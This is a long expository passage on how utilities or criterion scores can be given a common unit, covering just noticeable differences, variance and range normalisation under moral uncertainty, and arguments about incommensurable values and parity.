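The theorems rely on the fact that people overlook small differences, as the flat-hunter did. In an example from Luce, nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, though most people can taste an extra spoonful. In this model, a person strictly prefers x to y only when u(x) − u(y) exceeds a threshold δ, called the just noticeable difference. Psychologists usually set this threshold at the difference a person detects 75 per cent of the time.

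The threshold limits how far an analyst can stretch the utility scale, because every version of the scale with the same δ must have the same number of noticeable steps between two given options. Dividing each person's utility by their own δ makes one noticeable step equal to one unit for everyone.

To combine these scales, Argenziano and Gilboa assume a condition called Consistency. If two allocations differ only in what Ann receives, society prefers one of them exactly when Ann does. Society therefore notices a change in her consumption exactly when she does, whatever anyone else has. One step for Ann is always one step for society, and so is one step for Ben. The steps must then add up, and society's utility is

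u₀ = c + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ)uᵢ

for allocations that lie a whole number of steps apart for each person. In between, the theorem guarantees only that u₀ is continuous and rises with each person's utility.

The equal weights come from the half of Consistency that stops society from registering differences too small for a person to notice. Without it, society would still have to follow Ann's strict preferences, but a planner could multiply her weight by any number above 1. Argenziano and Gilboa summarise the full condition as "one person, one jnd". This is an ethical principle, much as equal capacity for satisfaction was for Robbins, but it has the advantage that psychologists can measure jnds.

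The results often agree with common moral opinion. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between a parking space and the shops, while other drivers may not, so giving the disabled driver the nearest space gains more noticeable steps. In a separate note, Argenziano and Gilboa apply Weber's law, the finding that noticeable steps in perception are equal on a logarithmic scale. If the smallest change in income people noticed were 5 per cent, £1,000 would be a full step for someone on £20,000 and a fifth of a step for someone on £100,000, which fits the usual case for progressive taxes.

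Wine is a harder case for the theory. A connoisseur perceives many steps between an excellent bottle and an ordinary one, and a novice perceives few, so under the theory the connoisseur should get the excellent bottle. Argenziano and Gilboa admit that this seems unfair, but reply that the novice could learn. In their two-period model, drinking good wine now makes the novice more sensitive later, so sharing it can produce more steps in total. This doesn't help a novice who cannot learn. It also doesn't show that people care much about every difference they notice. A piano tuner may reliably prefer one of two tunings that most people can't tell apart, without minding much which one she hears.

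Ng had derived a similar result in 1975, from the condition that society should follow a majority with a noticeable preference when nobody has the opposite one. He calls his result unweighted utilitarianism, but shows that it differs only in normalisation, because he sets every δ to 1 before adding. More importantly, he points out that Consistency assumes people care only about their own consumption. If Ben envies Ann's new car or breathes its exhaust, society should not simply adopt Ann's preference. Ng would hold other people's utility levels fixed instead of their consumption. That fixes the problem with Consistency, but consumer choices alone are then no longer enough to make the comparison.

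### Well-being as a quantity with a dimension

Kenneth Arrow once said he would like to be a utilitarian but had "nowhere those utilities come from". Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, takes this as a question about what kind of thing well-being is. We can add two people's heights, but it is unclear what adding the hardness of two minerals would mean. Many philosophers assume that well-being can be added, as height can. Nebel quotes Derek Parfit, who compared the well-being in a vast population to the milk in a heap of bottles that each contain one drop.

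In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel (2021) proposes treating a person's well-being as a quantity with a dimension, such as 2 utils, just as a mass is 2 kilograms and not 2. Like Morreau and Weymark's approach, this separates a real change in well-being from a change of unit, but it needs only one rule for the planner, where theirs needs a different rule for each scale.

Suppose the planner gives some priority to people below 50 utils. If an analyst switches to half-utils, the threshold becomes 100 half-utils and everyone's position relative to it is unchanged, so the ranking stays the same. If everyone's well-being actually doubles, the threshold remains at 50 utils, and the ranking can change because fewer people may be below it. Nebel compares the threshold to the year in a formula for a tree that doubles in height annually, and nobody infers from that formula that the year is the natural unit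 of time.

Nebel's framework assumes that Ann's well-being and Ben's have the same dimension, and none of this establishes that they do. If they don't, their levels of well-being can no more be compared than a temperature and a mass. Robbins could accept the whole framework and say that this assumption is false. A planner would still have some options. One rule sets a level of well-being for each person, counts how many people are above their own level, and uses individual rankings to break ties. It doesn't compare different people's gains and has no dictator, but someone has to choose the levels.

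Nebel also shows when comparing levels of well-being between people gives them a shared unit. Suppose experiences can follow one another, and their values add up as lengths do when rods are laid end to end. This alone gives Ann and Ben separate ratio scales. If we can also judge that one experience is exactly as good for Ann as having a certain experience twice is for Ben, then hers is worth two of his. Nebel proves that, given such judgements, adding up everyone's well-being is the only rule that satisfies a few further conditions, including anonymity (treating people alike) and the requirement that overall value also be additive. Without such judgements, his other conditions conflict with anonymity.

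### What carries over to criteria

For comfort and safety, the buyer is the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa could not find. A standard sequence works because one person can match a gain on one criterion against a gain on the other. Harsanyi's planner can also match Ann's gains against Ben's, but those matches are opinions about other people, whereas the buyer's are about what the buyer wants. Some criteria have no such buyer. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel give the example of how democratic a country is, which depends on elections, turnout, civil liberties and the independence of judges. No single person's satisfaction settles how much turnout makes up for a loss of civil liberties, so this case is closer to comparing people.

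Harsanyi's third condition is much less plausible for criteria than for people. If Ann and Ben are both indifferent between two gambles, the planner has little reason to prefer one. But the job-seeker who liked to have a high salary and a long holiday together was not indifferent between two gambles that gave him the same chance of a high salary and the same chance of a long holiday. An analyst who applies Harsanyi's theorem to criteria assumes that they do not interact in this way, but whether they do is a large part of what the analyst needs to find out.

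The mathematics of the common-unit test still applies if criterion scores replace people's utilities, but the result is weaker evidence of whether the criteria are commensurable. Scores that depend on separate features of a car always pass, whatever their scales. If the cars in a range differ only in engine size, and larger engines give better acceleration but worse fuel economy, no change improves both scores. The scores therefore fail the test, even though a buyer may know exactly how much acceleration is worth an extra litre of fuel.

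Noticeable steps would be a poor unit for criteria. A buyer may notice a slight difference in seat padding but not a doubling of a very small risk of death. Counting every noticeable step equally would give the padding more weight than the risk, and few buyers would accept that once they saw the accident figures.

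## Rules that set the unit from the spread of the scores

Every common unit so far has depended on somebody's judgement, such as a job-seeker's trade-offs or a planner's view of how two people's gains compare. An analyst may have no such judgement to use, only a table of scores. Several rules then set the unit by formula. They divide each criterion's scores by a measure of how widely those scores are spread, and then add the results:

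- Range normalisation divides by the gap between the best and worst scores.
- Mean-to-maximum normalisation divides by the gap between the best score and the average.
- Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Every criterion then has the same variance.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, apply the range rule to people, scoring each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Fleurbaey and Zuber remark in *Fair Utilitarianism* that this scale has appeared in the literature many times and been criticised almost as often. Adding range-normalised scores across criteria without further weights assumes that going from the worst level to the best is worth the same on every criterion. In swing weighting, people judge how much that change is worth on each criterion relative to the others.

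The three rules can give different results even for a simple table. Suppose four options score 10, 0, 0 and 0 on criterion X, and 0, 10, 10 and 0 on criterion Y.

| Rule | Unit for X | Unit for Y | Total for option 1 | Total for options 2 and 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | Options 1, 2 and 3 tie |
| Mean to maximum | 7.5 | 5 | 1.33 | 2 | Options 2 and 3 |
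| Variance | 4.33 | 5 | 2.31 | 2 | Option 1 |

### Giving moral theories an equal say

The most developed defence of the variance rule comes from moral philosophy. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal is that this person should score each option by the strength of the reasons each theory gives for choosing it, multiply each score by their credence (degree of belief) in the theory, and choose the option with the highest total. The credences act as weights, so the scores need a common unit.

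A choice of unit can easily make one theory outweigh the other. Average utilitarianism judges populations by their average well-being, and total utilitarianism judges them by the sum. Suppose the two theories agree about how much is at stake in a world with one person. In a world of eight billion people, raising everyone's well-being by one unit then counts for 1 on the average theory and eight billion on the total theory. The total theory will decide almost every question about population size, even for someone who barely believes it. If we assume instead that the theories agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory decides almost everything.

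MacAskill and colleagues want a unit that doesn't favour one theory over another, so their principle of equal say requires that theories with equal credence have, in some sense, equal influence over the person's decisions. They suggest, more speculatively, that the same approach could combine values such as human well-being and the state of the environment.

They use this principle to reject several rival rules. Andrew Sepielli had mentioned the mean-to-maximum rule, and Amartya Sen an equivalent of the mean-to-minimum rule, to argue that the range rule was arbitrary. Suppose a lenient theory gives nine options a score of 10 and one option 0, while a demanding theory gives one option 10 and nine options 0. The theories are mirror images, so a 10-point gap seems like it should count equally under both. But the distance from mean to maximum is 1 for the lenient theory and 9 for the demanding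 one, so the mean-to-maximum rule makes the gap count nine times as much under the lenient theory. The mean-to-minimum rule has the opposite bias.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on these rules, still finds the mean-to-maximum rule the most appealing. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he points out that the mean is what an agent would expect from choosing at random and the maximum is what it would get from choosing perfectly, so the rule makes the benefit of choosing well equal for every theory. On this view the mirror images do differ, because someone choosing at random would usually do well by the lenient theory and badly by the demanding one.

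The objection to the range rule uses the case of Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The absolutist theory has only two levels, permitted and forbidden, so the range rule makes one lie as bad as a drop from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. Under this rule, Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001 per cent.

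Variance normalisation does better, because most options lie close together on the utilitarian scale and its standard deviation is much smaller than its range. But it may still forbid Sophie to lie to save her family. Suppose one option in a million is at an extreme, equally often good or bad, and the rest score close to zero. The standard deviation is then about ten million lives. If half of all options break an absolute rule, which is the most favourable case for lying, the gap between permitted and forbidden is two standard deviations, or 20 million lives. With 1 per cent credence in absolutism, Sophie may lie only if it saves more than about 200,000 people. For her to be allowed to lie to save a family of four, extreme options would have to be rarer than about one in 2.6 quadrillion. Whether the variance rule avoids the conclusion its defenders find incredible therefore depends on how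 probable extreme options are.

### Two formal arguments for variance

MacAskill and colleagues give formal arguments as well as examples. In one argument, they measure a theory's influence on the choice by how far its scores are from being all equal, because a theory that gives every option the same score has no influence.

With n options, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and the points whose coordinates are all equal form a straight line. The nearest point on that line to (r₁, …, rₙ) has every coordinate equal to the mean m, because the mean minimises the sum of squared differences. The distance to the line is therefore

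√(Σ(rᵢ − m)²),

which is √n times the standard deviation. Since n is the same for every theory, equal distances require equal standard deviations. In the example, the scores on X are √75, or about 8.7, from the line and those on Y are 10 from it, so the rule has to stretch X relative to Y.

This argument assumes that distance means straight-line distance. If distance is instead the sum of the separate differences, the same reasoning supports equalising the average distance from the median. If distance is only the largest difference, the reasoning supports the range rule. MacAskill and colleagues accept that straight-line distance is not obviously correct, although it is the only one of these measures that treats every direction in the space alike.

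Their other argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how someone's credence is divided, and we add a tiny amount of credence ε to a theory T. This can change the choice between options A and B only if they were nearly tied beforehand. The chance that they were close enough is proportional to ε|T(A) − T(B)|. If the choice changes, the improvement according to T is |T(A) − T(B)|. The expected improvement is the product of the two, and so is proportional to (T(A) − T(B))².

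Adding these squares over all pairs of options gives a total proportional to the variance. In the example, three pairs of options differ by 10 on X and four pairs do on Y, so the totals are 300 and 400. The variances, 18.75 and 25, are in the same ratio. Therefore, if all theories have the same variance, a little extra credence brings each of them the same expected improvement.

If we count only the chance of changing the decision and ignore the size of the improvement, the squares disappear, and the argument supports equalising the average gap between pairs of options. MacAskill and colleagues think the size should count, because more is at stake for a theory in some decisions than in others. They tentatively conclude that variance is the best rule, since it is the only one that both arguments can support.

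### What happens when the list changes

Suppose a fifth option scores −10 on X and 0 on Y. It is worse than option 4 on X and no better on Y, so there is no reason to choose it. But including it doubles the range of X to 20. Option 1's advantage over option 4 falls to 0.5, while options 2 and 3 still have an advantage of 1, so the range rule no longer gives a tie and ranks options 2 and 3 first.

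Variance normalisation has the same problem. The standard deviations become 6.32 for X and 4.90 for Y, so option 1's 10 points on X are worth 1.58 units and the 10 points on Y are worth 2.04. The variance rule therefore also switches from option 1 to options 2 and 3. Armstrong notes that every rule of this kind violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Listing an option twice can also change the result of the variance rule. Options 2 and 3 have identical scores. If the analyst lists them as one option, X has scores of 10, 0 and 0, Y has scores of 0, 10 and 0, and all three rules give a tie. The variance rule therefore ranked option 1 higher only because the table listed the competing option twice. Duplicates never affect the range rule. A defender of variance can reply that options should carry probabilities, so that two copies of an option split the probability that one would have.

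Armstrong gives a harder case, in which the rules are applied to an agent's complete plans. Suppose the agent will face a choice that affects only theory X's scores in some circumstances, and one that affects only theory Y's in others. If the agent will also notice, before the X choice, whether a distant star looks redder or bluer than expected, its plans can specify that choice separately for each colour. Many plans now choose well for one colour and badly for the other, which puts them in the middle of X's scale. If the colours are equally likely, X's variance halves and its scores count for about 41 per cent more, although the star's colour makes no difference to how either theory scores outcomes. The range and mean-to-maximum rules give the same results as before. Armstrong calls the range rule the dumbest of the methods but finds that it has the best formal properties.

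One reply to the whole objection is that the other options provide evidence of how strong each person's preferences are. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag 2024) discusses a choice between two policies for five children. Under one policy, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the range rule covers only these two policies, the gap between them is one unit for every child, and the policy with more toys wins by four to one. If the rule also covers outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one toy becomes a tiny part of each child's range, and the policy with the cure wins. Dhillon and Mertens quote the general point that we can tell one person's preference is stronger than another's only if we know how both of them rank other options too.

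This reply works only if the list contains the right options, which is a reason to fix a reference set in advance. Peitler and Schlag prove that something has to give. Their planner ranks gambles by expected utility, respects unanimous preferences and treats people alike. Arrow's theorem assumes two further conditions, both of which they consider too strict:

- Preferences about unavailable options make no difference.
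- Removing an available option does not change how the others rank.

No rule satisfies all the conditions. A planner who keeps the condition on unavailable options and relaxes the one on removal gets range normalisation over the available options, while one who does the reverse gets range normalisation over all possible options. In both cases, the relaxed condition still prevents any option within everybody's existing range from affecting the ranking. The fifth option can affect the ranking because it is outside X's range.

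Fixing the reference set also prevents cycles. If the set contains only the two options being compared, each of these rules gives the better option the same advantage on every criterion where they differ, so an equally weighted comparison becomes a majority vote. Comparing the three flats in pairs would then produce the same cycle as before. MacAskill and colleagues prove a similar result for moral theories, and therefore recommend a broad set covering all the choices a person might face, weighted by how probable each one was before the person had any evidence. They admit that hardly anyone could calculate this, but reply that they are describing which choice is correct, which is separate from providing a practical procedure.

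But somebody still has to choose the set, and that choice can determine the outcome. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, and a government could require a single price of $30. The single price would lower students' consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay) from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise adults' from $61,250 to $80,000. The figures in the table are for groups of equal size.

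| Unit | Separate prices | Single price | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 71,250 | 82,500 | Single price |
| Each group's range over all prices from zero up | 0.50 | 0.39 | Separate prices |
| Each group's range over the two policies | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can handpick the reference set could justify nearly any decision. One way to limit this freedom is to ignore any option that is worse than another option for somebody and better for nobody. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) takes each person's range over the options that remain. This would exclude the fifth option and restore the tie. But it would not exclude a fifth option with scores of −10 and 11, which would also double X's range.

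### Equal say and equal units

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) defends normalised utilities by comparing them to an election, where every voter has one vote and nobody infers that the result matters equally to all of them. This is a good defence of the procedure, but it also shows why equal say is different from equal units. If Ann's best and worst options differ by a slightly nicer lunch and Ben's differ by the loss of his home, the range rule still gives both of them a range of one. They have an equal say, but a unit on Ben's scale is worth much more than a unit on Ann's.

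Some supporters of the range rule explain where its comparisons between people come from. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, treat the use of differences on the 0-to-1 scale to measure gains and losses as a normative judgement. They say that this treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not", and they cite Robbins in support. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, proves a theorem that begins with no comparisons between people and ends with full comparability. She says that if any one axiom is responsible, it must be anonymity, because it rules out scaling different people's utilities differently.

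MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three purposes a normalisation rule might have: to state how theories really compare, to limit the influence of theories that imply enormous stakes everywhere, or to provide a workable scale where there is no fact about how the theories compare. They think equal say is relevant to the last two purposes and disagree among themselves about the first. They also consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if a theory implies that little is at stake, perhaps we should represent it that way.

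The argument from voting power cannot settle this disagreement. It requires that the same increase in credence bring every theory the same expected improvement, but comparing improvements under different theories already takes a common unit, and the argument uses the unit set by the variance rule. The argument therefore shows that the rule is consistent with itself, but not that one standard deviation of moral importance is the same amount under every theory.

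The case for equal influence is even weaker for criteria, since impartiality does not require anyone to treat comfort and safety alike. An analyst who knows nothing about a car buyer's preferences might reasonably start with equal influence, but the buyer's first answer to a question about trade-offs would be a reason to abandon it.

### Equal ranges and equal value

Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, makes much stronger claims for variance normalisation. His method converts each criterion's scores into z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a score lies above or below that criterion's average, and then takes a weighted average of the z-scores. Wolfert claims that this puts the criteria into common units and is the only admissible way to combine their scores.

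In one of Wolfert's examples, an analyst compares five alternatives on cost and time, with equal weights. The cost scores run from 0 to 100 and the time scores from 40 to 60. For criteria to be comparable, Wolfert requires at least that they have the same range and the same minimum, so the analyst stretches the time scores to run from 0 to 100.

In the example, the scores represent costs from €10,000 to €1,000,000 and times from 80 to 120 days. If the scores are proportional to money and time, each day saved is worth €4,950 in the original table. Stretching the time scores raises this to €24,750, and converting to z-scores raises it to about €26,500. Nothing in the example shows that anyone would pay any of these amounts. Equal ranges represent equal value only if the decision-maker values saving €990,000 as much as saving 40 days, which cannot be calculated from the scores.

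Wolfert's own tables show that equal ranges and equal standard deviations are different standards. In one table, both criteria already run from 0 to 100, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The third alternative scores (100, 60) and the second (0, 100), so the third wins by 72 to 70. Converting to z-scores divides the scores by standard deviations of about 47 and 41, which puts the second alternative first. If equal ranges had given the criteria equal units, dividing by different standard deviations would make those units unequal.

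Wolfert concludes that the range rule fails because it lacks a common zero and can produce ties. But the zeros cancel in the difference between two alternatives' weighted sums, and a tie may be the right answer. He is right that a weighted sum is unreliable if someone changes the units without adjusting the weights. Dividing by the range or the standard deviation solves that problem, as does dividing by any other measure of spread that changes in proportion to the unit. The problem therefore gives no reason to choose the standard deviation over the range.

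His simplest example shows how much information z-scores discard. Job A scores 15 for growth opportunities and pays €50,000, while job B scores 20 and pays €45,000. The weights are 0.6 for growth and 0.4 for salary. With only two options, the better one on each criterion always gets a z-score of 1 and the worse one −1, so job B's weighted total is 0.2 and job A's is −0.2, and these totals would be the same if job A paid €500,000.

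A z-score measures how an option stands among its rivals, which is how D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci (2017) describe standardisation in *How to standardize (if you must)*. For example, because physicists publish far more than mathematicians, a university might compare each researcher's publications with those of others in the same field. This can show that two researchers are equally far above the average in their fields, but their work may still differ in value. D'Agostino and his co-authors do not claim that such comparisons always make sense.

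## Thought experiments about values that resist a common measure

Dividing scores by their range or standard deviation gives any table a common unit, even if the criteria share no real unit. Some philosophers argue that certain values have no common unit. Their evidence is mainly imagined choices, such as one between a career in law and a career in music, and the judgements that thoughtful people make about them.

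### No unit, no compensation, no ranking

In Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang remarks that "incommensurable" covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". For anyone who wants an absolute utility, it is important to keep three claims apart:

- No common unit: the scores on two criteria cannot be expressed in the same unit.
- No compensation: no gain on one criterion, however large, makes up for a loss on another.
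- No ranking: neither of two options is better, and they are not equally good.

Options can often be ranked without a common unit. Nobody knows how much creativity in sculpture equals a given amount in music, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. A car that scores 6 for comfort and 5 for safety is better than one that scores 5 for both, whatever the units. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of value*, defend Strong Pareto, the general principle that an option is better overall if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others.

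A buyer who uses comfort only to break ties in safety can rank every car, even though no gain in comfort makes up for a loss of safety. A feeling that nothing could replace what was lost is weak evidence that compensation is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with James Griffin's idea of irreplaceability. Someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate, even if they clearly prefer the vanilla.

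Ecological economists have their own terms for these distinctions. Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998), in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*, build on earlier work by O'Neill and call values strongly commensurable if a common measure shows the sizes of the differences between them, and weakly commensurable if it gives only their order. Munda (2013), in *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy*, specifies that strong commensurability needs an interval or ratio scale. A weighted sum therefore requires strong commensurability, while an absolute utility that only ranks options requires just the weak kind.

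Martinez-Alier and colleagues think environmental decisions usually lack a common measure of value. They defend "weak comparability", the view that some conflicts between values cannot be reduced to one measure but people can still choose rationally using practical judgement. In their main historical example, from the philosopher Otto Neurath, two factories produce the same goods. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, and the other uses 300 workers and 40 tons. Market prices would rank them, but Neurath thought a socialist planner would have no unit for comparing them. The value of the 60 tons saved depends on whether water or solar power will replace coal, and on whether people in the future would freeze without it.

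Much of this difficulty comes from not knowing the future. A planner who knew it would still have to weigh work today against cold homes later, but the example gives no reason to think the two lack a definite exchange rate.

Another argument comes from the philosopher Peter Geach. A good economist need not be a good person, so "good" has no meaning until we say "good what?", and the same place can be good as one kind of place and bad as another. This is right about the word, but the noun is usually clear from the choice being made. Someone buying a car wants to know which is the better car for her to buy, and that question already covers both comfort and safety.

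### Strict priority

One criterion has strict priority over another if every gain on it, however small, outweighs any loss on the other. This produces a lexicographic order, so called because dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties.

If all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a weighted sum can reproduce this order. With a weight of 11 on safety and 1 on comfort, one point of safety outweighs the full range of comfort. The buyer may insist that comfort never compensates for safety, but she ranks the options the same way as someone who values one point of safety as much as 11 points of comfort.

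If safety can take any value on a continuous scale, no absolute utility exists, whether it is a weighted sum or any other function with real numbers as its values. Debreu proved this in 1954. His argument can be put as follows, writing cars as (comfort, safety):

1. Suppose a function u represents the order. At any safety level s, the buyer prefers (1, s) to (0, s), so u(1, s) is greater than u(0, s).
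2. Between any two different real numbers there is a rational number, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. Choose one between u(0, s) and u(1, s) and call it q(s).
3. If t is a higher safety level than s, the buyer prefers even (0, t) to (1, s). So the whole gap between u(0, t) and u(1, t) lies above the gap for s, and q(t) is greater than q(s).
4. Every safety level therefore has its own rational number. But rational numbers can be arranged in an endless list and the points on a continuous scale cannot, so there are not enough rational numbers. The function u cannot exist.

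An analyst can still record this order by giving each car a pair of numbers and comparing the safety scores first.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Measured scores come in steps, so some finite weight, possibly a very large one, will always put safety first. If safety is measured to a thousandth of a point and comfort runs from 0 to 10, safety would need more than 10,000 times the weight of comfort. Few buyers who say that safety comes first would accept a miserable seat for an extra thousandth of a point of safety. They probably have larger differences in mind.

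A weaker kind of priority is easier to believe. Griffin suggests that enough of one value might outrank any amount of another. Knutsson defines a similar relation between bad things, called weak lexicality, in which some amount of one bad is worse than any amount of another. For instance, a year of torture may seem worse than any number of mild headaches. A common unit is still possible. Suppose n headaches together have a badness of 1 − 1/2ⁿ and the torture has a badness of 2. Each further headache adds half as much badness as the one before, so the total stays below 1, and no number of headaches is even half as bad as the torture.

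### The small-improvement argument

The case for options that cannot be ranked at all usually rests on an argument that Joseph Raz made well known and Chang named. Raz imagines someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument has three premises:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The same legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original.
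3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.

Premise 1 allows the two careers to be equally good. If they were, anything better than the original legal career would also be better than the musical one. That would include the improved legal career, which contradicts premise 3. So the original careers are not equally good either, and none of the three usual comparisons holds.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) confirm in *The case for comparability* that the reasoning is valid if "at least as good as" is transitive and "better" means "at least as good, but not the other way round". Premise 2 is hard to deny, but premises 1 and 3 are doubtful because people can easily mistake "I can't tell which is better" for "neither is better".

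People can make all three judgements even about options that differ on a single scale, if they overlook small differences as the flat-hunter did. If the original legal career has a value of 0, the musical one 0.6 and the improved legal one 1.2, people with a threshold of 1 notice only the difference between the two legal careers. *Comparative vagueness* (2026) uses such thresholds to explain what comparative sentences mean, and avoids some transitivity principles that would lead to paradox. If "at least as good as" is not transitive, the small-improvement argument fails.

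Larger improvements make this explanation less plausible. If two options differ by less than 1, raising either by more than 2 must make it noticeably better than the other. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* finds variations of this sort more promising at first sight. If a lawyer's salary could rise by half without settling the choice, overlooked small differences would probably not be the reason.

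### A set of weights instead of one

A numerical example can reproduce the pattern. Each career has two scores, the first for income and the second for artistic fulfilment. The legal career is A = (10, 0), the improved one is A+ = (11, 0) and the musical career is B = (0, 10). The person has no exact weight for income but accepts any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to fulfilment. One option ranks above another if its weighted total is at least as high at every weight in that range and higher at one or more.

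| Weight on income | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

A+ scores higher than A at every weight, so it ranks above A. But B scores higher than both legal careers at a weight of 0.4 and lower than both at 0.6, so neither ranks above or below B. No single weight gives this result. At 0.5, A and B tie, and the extra point of income puts A+ ahead of B.

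Unranked options need not be close in value. A career with no artistic fulfilment ranks above B only if its income score is at least 15 and below B only if that score is at most 6⅔, so the two are unranked at any score in between.

The totals change linearly with the weight, so only the two extreme weights need checking. A can therefore be recorded as the pair (4, 6) and B as (6, 4). Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* argues that no single number per option can represent such a relationship, but that a list of numbers might.

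Preferences that leave some pairs unranked are called incomplete. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a general theorem about incomplete preferences between lotteries. The preferences must be transitive and continuous, and they must satisfy independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. There is then a set U of utility functions such that

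p ≿ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U,

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome x. If the preferences are complete, one function is enough, and the theorem becomes the ordinary expected-utility theorem.

The theorem supplies a set of utilities for whole outcomes. Every utility in the set is a weighted sum of the criterion scores if and only if lotteries with the same expected score on every criterion are equally good. The job-seeker who wanted a high salary and a long holiday together violated this condition, so weights could not represent his preferences even if he ranked every lottery.

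### Four explanations of the same judgements

Philosophers disagree about why people refuse to rank the two careers, that is, about what the range of weights in the example represents.

One explanation is that there is a correct weight but nobody knows it. Suppose it is 0.49. Then A scores 4.9, B scores 5.1 and A+ scores 5.39, so B is better than A and A+ is better than B. Premises 1 and 3 are both false. No weight makes both true, because premise 1 holds only at exactly 0.5, where premise 3 fails.

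The judgements would still be understandable. The extra point of income reverses the ranking only if the correct weight lies between about 0.476 and 0.5, roughly 12 per cent of the range, so someone who knows only the range has good reason to doubt that the extra point changes the ranking. On this view, however, it is hard to say what the unknown fact could be, since a person might know everything about how both careers would go and still be unable to rank them.

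John Broome explains such cases as vagueness. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting his hairs won't settle the matter. Similarly, it may be indeterminate which of careers A and B is better. Each admissible weight makes "better" precise in one way, and under each, A is better than B, worse than B or equally good, but no fact determines which weight to use.

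Broome also argues that vagueness is incompatible with true incomparability. Imagine comparing a series of legal careers with rising salaries to the same musical career. At low salaries music is better, and at high salaries law is. If a band of legal careers in between were incomparable with the musical career, its upper edge would presumably be vague. Near that edge, it would be false that music is better and indeterminate whether law is. Broome's "collapsing principle" excludes this combination. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. The edge would therefore have to be perfectly sharp, which is hard to believe of a word like "better", so Broome concludes that there is no such band.

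The collapsing principle has counterexamples. Dorr and colleagues imagine a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, when it is still indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle then implies that the statue is heavier, although this was supposed to be indeterminate. *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* discusses two ways to answer objections to the principle, but Broome's argument now depends on a claim that is at least as controversial as its conclusion.

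Raz accepts the small-improvement argument. He concludes that neither career is better, that they are not equal, and that no other comparison holds between them. He even thinks some values depend on incomparability. Someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month is normally indignant, and Raz thinks refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being a companion. Chang objects that incomparability would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The example is also poor evidence about the values themselves, since a person may have good reason to refuse a comparison that could be made.

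Chang's own explanation is parity. In Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, she argues that no two bearers of value are beyond comparison, because two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. (Options on a par are still incomparable in the sense that neither is better and they are not equally good, but Chang keeps that word for options with no positive relation at all.)

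Chang's argument starts from Michelangelo and Mozart, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly worse than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks a small difference of a single kind cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo.

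This argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap: if removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, a single grain is still a heap. If "comparable" is vague, each small step should look harmless even if the conclusion is false. Rabinowicz gives parity a clearer meaning. On his account, x is better than y if reason requires us to prefer x, and the two are on a par if reason permits either preference. The weights from 0.4 to 0.6 then represent permissible preferences, and A and B are on a par because A comes out better on some of these weights and B on others.

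All four explanations predict that informed people will decline to rank the careers and that a small raise won't change their minds. So these judgements can show that no single weight describes how someone compares careers, but not whether a correct weight exists. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes a similar criticism, that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better". Agreement among readers wouldn't help distinguish them, since people can also agree that someone is a borderline case of baldness.

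### Is everything comparable?

Dorr and colleagues use a different kind of evidence, the inferences that English speakers treat as obvious. They defend Comparability, the principle that if a comparative such as "better" or "funnier" applies to two things at all, one of them is at least as good, or as funny, as the other.

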